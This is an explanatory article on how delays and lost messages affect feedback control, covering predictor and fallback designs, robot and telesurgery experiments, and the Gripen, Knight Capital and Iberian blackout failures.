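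Nilsson derives the controller gains that minimise a weighted average of squared deviations and squared commands. A computer can calculate these gains beforehand and store them in a table, so the controller only has to look up the gains for the measured delay. The proof requires known probability distributions for the sensor-to-controller and controller-to-actuator delays, independence between successive delays, and a total delay shorter than one period. The controller must also know when its earlier commands took effect, so the actuator has to report back. If the delays are random and independent, this report is certain to arrive in time only if each delay is less than a third of the period. If the network gives such reports priority, each delay only has to be less than half the period.

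Real delays are often correlated, because a busy network tends to stay busy. Nilsson and Bernhardsson therefore added a network state, such as low, medium or high load, and used a separate table of gains for each state. The controller must then also know the current network state. Nilsson also analysed a controller that waits a set time for a measurement and, if none arrives, computes a command from its prediction.

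### Sending only when the error is large

The designs so far take network traffic as given, but a sensor can also reduce it, which shortens delays for every loop on the network. In the scheme that Hespanha and colleagues call controlled communication, the sensor runs its own copy of the estimator used at the other end of the network. This lets it calculate the error in the remote estimate and send a message only when that error is large.

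Suppose a quantity moves up or down by 1 at random at each step. A sensor that reports whenever the value is 3 away from the last report sends one message every nine steps on average, and the remote estimate has an average squared error of 1.33. A sensor that reports every ninth step sends the same number of messages, but the average squared error is 4. Xu and Hespanha proved that a rule of the first kind, in which the sensor sends only when the error leaves a certain region around zero, is the best possible for linear plants with Gaussian noise if each message carries a fixed penalty, the sensor measures the whole state and the network loses no messages.

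If a sensor is almost certain to send when the estimation error is very large, it can send less often and the average squared error still stays bounded up to the same critical loss probability, 1/λ², as with a message at every step. But the sensor needs a processor to maintain a copy of the remote estimate, and an immediate acknowledgement of each delivery. Without acknowledgements, that copy becomes wrong after the first loss, and the controller cannot tell a lost message from a sensor with nothing to report.

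When several sensors share one line, a related rule called try-once-discard gives the next turn to the sensor with the largest weighted error. A sensor that doesn't get the line discards its packet and makes a new one from fresh data. Zhang and colleagues note that this rule, unlike a token ring, does not guarantee every sensor a turn in each round.

### After a loss

Many actuators cannot run a model or store a schedule, so after a loss they can only hold the last command or apply zero. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compared these two rules for the plant x(k+1) = λx(k) + u(k), where each command is lost independently with probability p. Both rules can keep the average squared deviation bounded for the same loss probabilities, p < 1/λ², but they perform differently.

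If only the deviations count, zero is always better. Starting from a deviation of 1, the expected sum of squared deviations under the best fixed gain is

zero: 1 / (1 − pλ²)

hold: (1 − p²λ²) / (1 − pλ²)²

For λ = 1.2 and 10 per cent loss, the sum is 1.17 with zero and 1.35 with hold. At 50 per cent loss, the sums rise to 3.6 and 8.2. With zero, the best gain is λ at any loss rate, so one delivered command removes the whole deviation. With hold, the best gain at 50 per cent loss is only 0.375, because a stronger command would overshoot if the actuator had to repeat it.

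Schenato found that hold is better when strong commands are heavily penalized and losses are fairly rare. The best commands are then small and change slowly, so the previous command is a good substitute for a missing one. Near the critical loss probability, long runs of losses bring back the overshoot, and zero is again better.

Other rules fall between hold and zero. In a design by Yu and colleagues, described in the 2007 survey, the controller multiplies the last measurement it received by one gain after a delivery, another after one loss, and a third after two. Setting all the gains equal gives the hold rule, and setting the gains after any loss to zero gives the zero rule. Liberatore proposed including a second, more cautious command in each packet, for use if the next packet is late.

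Resending the lost packet is usually worse than any of these. If the network in the running example can carry one measurement per step and delivers every measurement in order, resending a lost measurement delays the new one, and every later measurement also arrives one step late. With a gain of 1.2, one lost packet therefore makes the loop permanently unstable. If the sensor drops the old packet instead, the controller uses old data for one step and then recovers. Resending can be worthwhile if a measurement shows only part of the state and the sensor has no processor to estimate the whole.

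### Learned predictors and controllers

For nonlinear plants, the prediction usually has no simple formula, and computing it can take too long. Two papers from 2025 replace the computation with a neural operator, a neural network that takes whole functions as input, such as the recent history of commands. *Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays via delay-adaptive neural operator approximate predictors* (2025) proves that such a network can approximate the exact predictor as closely as desired if the states, commands and delays stay within fixed bounds. The proof does not establish how large the network must be or how much training data it needs.

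*Delay compensation of multi-input distinct delay nonlinear systems via neural operators* (2025) treats plants with several inputs, each with its own delay. If the neural operator's error is below a threshold, the plant ends up near its target, but not necessarily on it. Similarly, in the running example, if each prediction is wrong by at most 0.1, the deviation eventually stays within 0.15 of zero. For the nonlinear plants, the guarantee holds only for a limited set of starting states and only if the error is below the threshold.

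Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from trial and error. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) address random delays, and *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) addresses delays that the controller cannot observe. Good performance in training does not by itself establish a stability region, because delays during deployment may follow patterns that did not occur in training.

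### The price of tolerance

The simplest way to tolerate delay is to lower the gain. This requires no clocks and little knowledge of the plant, but it makes the loop slower. In the running example, a gain of 1 removes the deviation in one step if the data are fresh. With data one step old, the fastest-settling fixed gain is 0.25, which eventually halves the deviation at each step. With data ten steps old, it is 0.035, which eventually reduces the deviation by only about 9 per cent a step. Gains this low cannot be used on an unstable plant.

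The alternative is to move some decisions to the plant by giving it a model, a schedule, a fallback command or the entire controller. The plant can then respond quickly even if the network is slow, but the central controller has less influence over it. If the schedule contains ten commands, the actuator may carry out nine of them after conditions have changed. The central controller can replace the schedule only if a new message gets through, so during a long burst of losses the plant follows the old schedule even if it is wrong.

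## Laboratory experiments with delayed loops

A stability theorem applies to any control loop that meets its assumptions, but whether a real loop meets them has to be tested. Experimenters can do this by adding a known delay to a working loop and measuring what changes. They have done so with conventional controllers, robots run by large neural networks, and people.

### Conventional controllers

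Zhang and colleagues tested their predictor on Case Western's campus network, using two computers. One simulated the plant and the other ran the controller, and every measurement and command crossed the network amid ordinary campus traffic. The plant was

dx₁/dt = 5x₂, dx₂/dt = u

with the gain K = [25, 10]. Without delay, this loop overshoots a new target by about 21 per cent before it settles. Over the network the overshoot was larger. With the predictor switched on, the response was nearly the same as without a network. The predictor also worked when the simulated plant followed 5 sin x₂ instead of 5x₂, although its model was still linear.

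The article does not give the test's measured delays, sampling period or number of runs. By a rough estimate from the plant's equations, a constant delay of about 61 milliseconds would make the loop unstable if measurement were continuous. The loop remained stable over the network, so the typical delay, plus the half sampling period that a hold adds on average, was probably shorter than that. The computers communicated by TCP, which resends lost packets, so the loop had delays but no lost data. The test therefore supports the predictor but provides no evidence for the article's theorems on packet loss.

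Mager, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback Control Goes Wireless*, used physical plants, which have the friction, worn gears and limited track that a simulated plant lacks. They balanced poles on motorized carts, an unstable plant, over a low-power wireless network of 20 devices spread through an office building. Messages needed up to three hops between devices. Two remote controllers kept two poles upright with an update every 45 milliseconds, even while someone carried a controller around the building. The network lost no messages in that run, and the timing varied by less than 25 microseconds either way.

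The researchers then placed one controller close to its cart and lengthened the update interval in steps of 10 milliseconds until the controller could no longer balance the pole. The cart travelled 3.40 metres during a run at 20 milliseconds and 9.78 metres at 50 milliseconds, the longest interval that worked. The pole stayed up in both cases, but keeping it up took much more movement at the longer interval.

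With the interval back at 20 milliseconds, Mager and colleagues made both devices discard messages at random. The controller still balanced the pole when each device discarded 75 per cent of its messages. This agrees with the theory of random loss; if the pole behaved like a half-metre stick, for example, the critical loss probability at this interval would be about 84 per cent. At 75 per cent loss, new commands reached the cart only every 80 milliseconds on average, a longer gap than the loop could tolerate when updates were regular. The loop likely tolerated it partly because random losses left the delay of each delivered message unchanged, while a longer update interval also lengthened the delay.

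The last test cut off up to 40 messages in a row, or 0.8 seconds of control, every 10 seconds. The pole began to fall at an accelerating rate, and when messages resumed, the controller applied its maximum of 10 volts and needed one to two seconds to recover. How far the pole fell depended on its state just before the messages stopped. The tilt of a balanced half-metre stick can grow about 35-fold in 0.8 seconds, according to the growth-rate formula, so a pole that was already leaning could have passed the point of recovery.

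These controllers received direct measurements of position and angle. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) examines an automatic lane-keeping controller that steers using delayed camera images, and finds that its performance does not decline in proportion to the delay.

### Robots that compute slowly

In some recent robots, the controller's computing time causes most of the delay. These robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One computation typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but the robot needs a new command every 20 or 30 milliseconds. The model therefore produces a "chunk" of perhaps 50 future actions at a time, like the schedules of commands that protect a plant against lost packets.

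A robot can stop at the end of each chunk of actions and wait for the next, or keep moving while the model computes. If it keeps moving, the new chunk is based on an old image and may not fit what the robot has done since. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of an arm whose old plan passes above an obstacle and whose new plan passes below it. Switching plans halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging them can steer the arm into the obstacle.

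Their remedy, real-time chunking, holds fixed the actions that the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and the model generates a continuation that fits them. Like the step-matrix model, which includes the previous command in its state, the method accounts for commands already on their way.

Black and colleagues tested the method in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, on 12 tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. In *PACT-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with the same trained model and compared more methods. The table gives success rates in per cent for each delay, measured in control steps.

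| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to each chunk when it is ready | 75.1 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 48.9 |
| Real-time chunking | 89.3 | 84.8 | 75.0 | 62.2 |
| Real-time chunking learned in training | 88.5 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 72.1 |
| Choose among four chunks using a newer observation | 91.1 | 89.4 | 85.6 | 77.2 |

Each figure comes from 2,048 runs, so chance can explain differences of only about two or three points. But the controller also started new chunks less often when the delay was longer, every step with a one-step delay and every four steps with a four-step delay. Each action was therefore based on data that were one step old in the first case and four to seven steps old in the second. A slow model causes both problems, so the test is realistic, but it does not isolate the effect of delay.

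In *JEPA-Tuner*, Qu, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison. They tested π0.5, a model that Black and colleagues had also used, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The robot carried out ten actions from each chunk and simply switched to each new one. When the delay rose from five steps to ten, success fell from 94.5 to 73.5 per cent. The model, the tasks and the update interval stayed the same, so the older information caused the drop. With a delay of 15 steps, success was 32.4 per cent, but the robot also carried out 15 actions from each chunk.

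*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) covers an even longer range of delays. With a smaller model on LIBERO, success fell from about 61 per cent without delay to between 10 and 12 per cent with a delay of 20 steps. The decline was probably steeper because the robot carried out all 50 actions in every chunk, so it could not skip those whose time had passed. Delays of this size are plausible in practice. At 50 commands a second, Agouzoul estimates a delay of two steps for a model running on the robot's own computer, three for a nearby server reached over 4G, and 13 for a slow cloud server reached over 4G.

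### What restores a robot's performance

Prediction helps learned controllers too. Qu and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the model's internal summary of the scene at the start of the next chunk, given the actions the robot is about to carry out. This raised the success rate of π0.5 from 73.5 to 85.4 per cent at ten steps of delay, and from 32.4 to 58.2 per cent at 15. Even with prediction, success was far lower at 15 steps than at five.

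Newer observations can help more than a better prediction. Agouzoul compared four remedies, and the best at most delays was a small network that runs at every control step and uses the latest observation to adjust each action in the large model's older plan. On LIBERO, its success rate stayed in the mid-to-high 60s at delays of up to 15 steps and was about 58 per cent at 20 steps. These figures assume that the small network itself adds no delay. Real-time chunking had the highest success rate without delay, about 75 per cent, but fell to about 20 per cent at 20 steps.

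*πR²* (2026) uses a similar division of labour. Its robot processes camera images slowly but updates its actions quickly from the current positions of its joints. Old images did much less harm when the robot had this up-to-date information about its own arm. As computing time increased across three settings, the success rate of a robot that simply switched chunks fell from 0.33 to 0.29 and then 0.22, while the success rate with fast joint updates was 0.43, 0.42 and 0.45.

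Zhu and colleagues tested the value of newer information most directly. Their robot generates several chunks from the old observation, then uses a newer observation to choose among them just before it has to switch. For comparison, they also had the robot choose with the old observation. They ran 50 trials per method on each of three real two-armed tasks, such as loading a dishwasher. Average success was 60.0 per cent with a single chunk, 64.7 per cent when the robot chose with the old observation, and 82.0 per cent when it chose with the new one. The model and the number of candidate chunks were the same in the last two conditions, so neither can explain the gain.

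The size of the gain is surprising, however. If the delay on the robot matched the computing times that Zhu and colleagues measured, the newer observation was only one control step, or 33 milliseconds, more recent. In simulation, at the same delay of two steps, their method improved π0.5's success by only 2 points. With 150 trials in each condition, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point gain, but another laboratory should repeat the test. Simulation does support the explanation that the newer observation helps. At a delay of one step, where the newer and older observations are the same, choosing among chunks slightly lowered the average success rate on LIBERO.

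### Real robots and distant servers

Black and colleagues also tested real-time chunking on a physical two-armed robot, with tasks that included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and folding laundry. Computing and the local network already caused a delay of roughly 100 milliseconds, and the experimenters added another 100 or 200. They ran 480 trials, which took 28 hours of robot time.

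Averaging successive chunks failed completely at both added delays, because the arms oscillated strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. A robot that paused between chunks still worked, but its progress slowed steadily as the delay increased. It moved for half a second per chunk and then waited, so 200 milliseconds of extra delay reduced its share of time in motion from about 85 to 63 per cent. With real-time chunking, the rate of progress did not fall.

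That last result does not agree with the simulations. Qu and colleagues found that with a delay of 15 steps, close to the longest in the real test, real-time chunking with the same model succeeded in 31.1 per cent of trials, no better than switching chunks. The two tests measured different things. The main score in the real test was progress per unit of time, and all but one of the tasks let the robot retry until time ran out. In the candle task, the only one without retries, real-time chunking did much better than pausing. Real-time chunking may therefore keep a robot moving smoothly without preventing every mistake that old images cause.

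In the test with the longest delay, Qu and colleagues controlled a small robot arm in Minnesota from a computer in New York, with a measured response time of 0.8 to 0.9 seconds. The robot requested each new chunk one second before it was due, compared with half a second when the model ran locally. They ran 20 trials of each task and method. The table shows the results for simple switching. Jump size is the average change in the commanded position at the start of a new chunk, in standardized units.

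| Task | Success, 0.5 s | Success, 1.0 s | Jump, 0.5 s | Jump, 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cube in a tray | 60% | 65% | 0.411 | 0.837 |
| Pick the blue cube and place it | 35% | 45% | 0.343 | 0.700 |

The movements became twice as jerky, but success did not fall. The differences in success were only one or two trials out of 20, so they are no evidence that delay helps. A cube on a table stays where it is while the robot computes, so the data about it barely go out of date. In the Kinetix tasks, objects fall, swing and roll, and four steps of delay reduced success by a third compared with one step. As in the theory, the harm depends on how much the plant changes during the delay.

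### People operating through a delay

Researchers in remote surgery have run careful experiments on people, because surgeons need to know how far away a patient can be. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, asked 34 people, ranging from medical students to surgeons experienced with surgical robots, to perform four tasks with such a robot. The target platform moved back and forth by about a centimetre, 12 times a minute, to imitate breathing and other movements in the body. The table gives typical completion times in seconds.

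| Task | No delay | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert forceps into nine holes in order | 18.8 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
| Pass a rope from hand to hand | 39.6 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| Move sticks with one hand | 27.2 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 42.3 |
| Move rings with both hands | 40.7 | 47.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |

With a delay of 150 milliseconds, the tasks took between 36 and 56 per cent longer than with no delay. The extra nine seconds in the first task equal about 60 such delays, or nearly seven for each hole, so people evidently needed more corrections or waited between them. The forceps also travelled further as the delay increased. Completion times continued to rise at 200 and 300 milliseconds. Short delays had less effect on faults, such as dropped sticks, but these rose steeply between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

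Nankaku and colleagues concluded that delays up to 100 milliseconds may be acceptable. Their participants all experienced the delays in order from shortest to longest, so practice could have hidden some of the harm from long delays, and tiredness could have exaggerated it.

*Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* (Ichihara and Miura, 2025) describes a later experiment that put the delays in random order. Students without surgical experience sewed up a simulated bowel five times at each of seven delays from 0 to 300 milliseconds, and the experimenters analysed data from seven of the eight participants. Completion time rose over the whole range. The positioning error of the stitches rose between 0 and 100 milliseconds, but not clearly beyond that.

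The error stopped rising because many participants adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy at delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds, making a small movement and waiting to see its effect before making the next. At short delays they apparently did not notice the problem and carried on as usual while their accuracy declined. Ichihara and Miura base this interpretation on brain measurements, in which activity in the region controlling the right hand changed only at delays of about 150 milliseconds or more. That threshold is uncertain because there were only seven participants and the published statistics are consistent with a test that counts every repetition as an independent observation.

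In the hand-worked loop with a gain of 1.2 and data one step old, the swings grew. If the controller acts only at every second step, each command is based on a measurement that already includes the effect of the last one. The deviation then shrinks to a fifth of its size every two steps, so the loop is stable, though half as fast as with fresh data. Waiting works here because the plant stays still between commands. Someone balancing a stick cannot wait this way, because the stick falls in the meantime.

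At longer delays, waiting adds substantially to the time a task takes. In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, operators moved pegs with a remote robot at delays of up to 900 milliseconds. The task took 202 seconds at a delay of 600 milliseconds and about 280 seconds at 900. A simulated copy of the robot, which showed operators a prediction of its movements, cut the time by 6.4 per cent at 600 milliseconds and by 13.6 per cent at 900. Even with the prediction, the task took about 20 per cent longer at 900 milliseconds than it did at 600 without the prediction.

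People who do not wait for delayed feedback can make the same growing corrections as a simple controller. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites a review which found that surgeons approach a target normally at short delays but oscillate around it at longer ones. It also cites a study in which operators failed to complete their task when the delay exceeded 800 milliseconds.

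Short delays do not always have a detectable effect in more realistic operations. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, eight senior surgeons and eight trainees operated on pigs with added delays of up to 200 milliseconds. Operating times did not differ significantly, but the senior surgeons tended to give lower ratings to delays of 150 milliseconds or more. Because operating times vary for many reasons and the groups were small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate slowdown.

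### Does training help?

Skilled surgeons perform better than beginners at the same delay. In the experiment by Nankaku and colleagues, five surgeons experienced in robotic surgery worked about as fast with a 100-millisecond delay as people with no surgical experience did without delay. But experience did not make them less sensitive to delay. When the delay rose from 100 to 150 milliseconds, their completion times increased by 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the task, compared with 13 to 24 per cent for all participants together.

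This compares people with different careers and does not test the effect of training. Neither Nankaku and colleagues nor Ichihara and Miura compared people who had practised with and without a delay, and the practice runs in both experiments had no delay. How much specific training would help remains an open question.

*Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a remote-driving experiment in a simulator, in which nine licensed drivers first practised with a long delay and then drove 11 tasks in random order, three times each. Because everyone practised, the results cannot show what effect the practice had. A run counted as valid only if the vehicle did not roll over or stay off the road for five seconds. This rule makes the valid runs easier to compare, but averages over them leave out the worst failures.

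In a real vehicle, the network may not be the main source of delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The lag was generally low but reached 750 milliseconds, including the time the steering system needed to respond. The experimenters considered the vehicle safe only below 20 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the vehicle travels about 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds. They judged this limit from one short recording rather than from tests at several speeds.

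### Rare bursts and unfamiliar faults

By varying only the delay, experimenters can establish that it causes harm and measure how the harm grows. But the resulting curve applies only to the task they tested. A delay of just a tenth of a second slowed surgeons working on a moving target, while a robot arm placed a motionless cube as well with a full second of warning time as with half a second. Finding the safe delay for a new task requires measuring it again, or at least finding out how quickly the plant changes.

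Most of these experiments also used constant delays. Nankaku and colleagues state that their simulated network had no variation in delay and lost no packets. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) reports that the delay on a working robot fluctuates with network traffic, processor scheduling and the length of the command queue, and is difficult to estimate precisely. Variation can itself destabilize a loop, so a system that passes tests at constant delays of 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds may still fail when its delay varies between those values.

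Short experiments also tend to miss rare events. In the earlier example of a link that loses half its packets, a run of 16 losses occurs about every 3.6 hours on average, so a half-hour experiment has only a 13 per cent chance of including one. Small numbers of trials leave similar uncertainty. In one condition, a robot tested by Qu and colleagues succeeded in all 20 trials, but even a true failure rate of 14 per cent would produce this result one time in 20. Experimenters can create bursts of losses deliberately, as Mager and colleagues did, to learn what a burst of a given length does, but they need records from systems in use to learn how often such bursts occur.

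Faults other than delay may interrupt a real operation. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports five operations with a delay of about 12 milliseconds, far below any limit found in the laboratory. The only interruption came in the first operation, when a local cable became disconnected and the bedside surgeon had to take over.

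## Deployed systems in which corrections came too late

Accident investigators start with a failure and reconstruct the delay from recordings, logs and interviews. They can establish that late corrections cause real systems to fail, but not how often, because they don't investigate the flights or trading days on which the correction arrived in time. They also cannot rerun the event with only the delay changed, so each case leaves other possible causes, such as poor design, missing equipment or untested software. One way to weigh these causes is to ask whether a faster correction would have prevented the damage even with the original fault present.

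### The Gripen crashes

The JAS 39 Gripen is a Swedish fighter that is unstable in flight. Its computers constantly move the control surfaces to keep it steady, while the pilot steers with the same surfaces. On 2 February 1989, the first prototype began to swing violently from side to side as it came in to land from its sixth flight, according to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*. FFV Aerotech's *Haveri med JAS 39 Gripen* (1989), a staff notice from the same day, describes how the aircraft touched down, veered and overturned. The pilot had only minor injuries. On 8 August 1993, he lost control of the first production aircraft during a display over central Stockholm, and it crashed.

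Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, blamed flaws in the control system for both crashes. Its report on the second, *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), reconstructs the flight from several on-board recorders. The aircraft was finishing a slow left turn at a height of 270 metres when the pilot pushed the stick hard right to level the wings. The roll accelerated about 25 per cent faster than in that morning's rehearsal. The pilot reversed the stick early, but the aircraft still rolled about 20 degrees past level.

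The reversal drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, after which the aircraft responded later and later to the stick. It overshot again, by about 35 degrees, and its nose dropped below the horizon. The pilot pulled back hard. Because of the delays, the stabilising system was also raising the nose, and the two commands together pitched the aircraft up too fast for the surfaces to stop it, even with the stick fully forward. It stalled about 2.5 seconds after the pilot began to level the wings. The pilot ejected at 6.2 seconds and was unhurt.

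As in the hand-worked loop with old data, corrections for an earlier deviation added to the present one. The delay came from the actuators. Suppose a command swings back and forth like a sine wave, and at its fastest it calls for r times the speed that the actuator can reach. If r is above about 1.9, the actuator moves at full speed all the time and reverses only when the command comes back to meet it. Its movement then lags the command by

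arccos(π / 2r)

and reaches only π/2r of the commanded size. For r = 2 the lag is 38 degrees, and for r = 3 it is 58 degrees, with about half the intended movement. In *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen*, Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997) of Saab, the manufacturer, put the usual safety margin of such an aircraft at 45 degrees. A command 2.2 times too fast would use up all of it.

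Larger and faster stick movements made the control surfaces lag further behind, whereas a network's delay usually does not depend on how strongly the controller reacts. The remedy was therefore to reduce the control inputs. According to Statens haverikommission, the only thing a pilot can do in an oscillation of this kind is let go of the stick.

The aircraft had a warning for control surfaces moving at their maximum speed, but the pilot heard it about 2.2 seconds after a surface first reached that speed, when the aircraft was already out of control. The designers had deliberately added about one second of this delay to every warning to reduce false alarms from certain sensors, without analysing how it would affect each warning. A few months earlier, test pilots had recommended toning this warning down or removing it, because it came on during hard manoeuvres in which they noticed nothing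 wrong.

Without the deliberate one-second delay, the warning would have sounded at about the moment the pilot began the final pull. The pilot might have cut the pull short by reacting very quickly, but the investigators doubted that a pilot in a critical situation would notice a warning presented this way at all. A faster warning alone would probably not have saved the aircraft.

The investigators found a much earlier and better opportunity to correct the problem. While Saab was developing this version of the software, an engineer had stalled the simulated aircraft with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot could reproduce the stall, though less easily, and judged the margin sufficient because pilots would not normally fly that way. The reviewers marked the report "No action" and closed it. But in a comparison of landings, all three test pilots had moved the stick less in the simulator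 than in real flight, two of them less than a third as much. The simulator was therefore a poor guide to what a pilot might do under pressure.

The design flaw did harm by creating the delay, so it is not really a competing explanation. Other explanations are weaker. The pilot flew at an average angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air) of 21.7 degrees, above the limit of 20. This contributed, because it switched off an automatic trim function and so changed the stick's starting position, but later simulations produced the same stall well below 20 degrees. The investigators also looked for turbulence, lightning, sabotage, radio interference and bird strikes, and found no sign that any of them contributed. When they fed the recorded data into a model of the control system, its output matched the recorded movements of the control surfaces, so the system had worked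 as designed.

The 1989 crash is weaker evidence for the details of the mechanism, although the board's comparison of the two crashes clearly identifies their common source. According to FV-nytt (1994), Sweden's parliamentary commission on the project concluded that the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control-system problems in the years before the 1989 crash.

Saab later limited the commands in software before they reached the actuators, and added compensation to reduce the lag. The patent, *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system*, requires that sufficiently slow commands pass through unchanged. French engineers working on the Rafale, a fighter of the same generation, had told the Swedish board that they always reserved enough control for the stabilising system, even if that meant ignoring the pilot, and accepted some loss of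 performance.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software made trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying most of its findings.

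Knight Capital's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so the eighth server began running the old function without its counter.

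In control terms, the router had lost its feedback. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but the router never received this information and kept sending more orders.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | First automatic e-mail naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 8:01 to 9:30 | 97 such e-mails go out to a group of staff |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up |
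| Next 45 minutes | The router makes over 4 million trades while staff search for the cause |

The order gives only totals, which work out to an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, so its total position had grown by roughly $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected. At the average rate, the router would have passed that limit in less than a second. Even at an eighth of that rate, it would have passed the limit in under seven seconds, too quickly for any person to enforce it.

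Nothing enforced it automatically either. The monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, raised no alarms and did not display the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports were wrong just when staff needed them. The account held positions from several sources, which made the problem harder to trace.

However, staff spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis. They saw at the market's opening that something was wrong, and disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the system while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

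That correction made the problem worse because the technicians had misdiagnosed the fault, not because their data were old. They evidently suspected the new software, but the trouble came from the server that lacked it. The same mistake would have done harm even with up-to-date positions, although quick and accurate feedback might have led them to reverse it sooner.

An earlier stop would almost certainly have worked. If the positions grew steadily, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have left Knight with positions of about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion. According to the SEC, acting on the e-mails before 9:30 could have prevented the losses entirely. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

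Untested software, the obvious rival explanation, explains why the trading started but not why the loss reached $460 million. A second technician checking the installation could have prevented the trading. But even with the same faulty code, an automatic stop at the account's limit would have made the loss tiny by comparison. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so its engineers could have built the missing protection. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks generated prices from leftover test data. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send bad orders too.

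### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within seconds of 12:33. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of consumption and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* page describes the event as the first of its kind, a blackout caused by excessive voltage.

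Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between parts of a grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high. If the voltage rises too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves. They then stop absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage further and disconnects more generators, so beyond a certain point the grid behaves like an unstable plant.

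The timeline below comes mostly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), as the panel presented it to the press. The last entry is from the Spanish government's inquiry, the *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 10:30 | First significant swings in voltage |
| 12:32 | About 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity is connected |
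| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage is zero |

The lost generation in these three events tripled in the first 19 seconds and nearly doubled again in the next second. The cascade took 24 seconds from the first event to the separation from France.

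Operators had been acting throughout the late morning. When power began to oscillate between regions, they followed an agreed French and Spanish procedure that damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. The voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected reactors to support it. This was the right command at the time, but the reactors stayed disconnected after the voltage began to rise, much as a hold keeps applying an old command. Reconnecting them required decisions and manual switching, and the operators had no time for this, according to Power Magazine's account of the report.

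Until about 12:32, operators could therefore still intervene by switching reactors, which the panel found had helped to steady the voltage. After the first large disconnection at 12:32:57, only automatic devices could have acted in time.

Both countries' defence plans automatically cut off consumers when the frequency fell, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off consumers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so it was the wrong response even if it was fast enough.

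Explanations other than late correction are stronger here than in the other two cases. The panel found no single cause. Many renewable generators ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Many generators' protection settings did not follow the rules or suit the needs of the grid. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so voltage could rise only a little further before generators disconnected.

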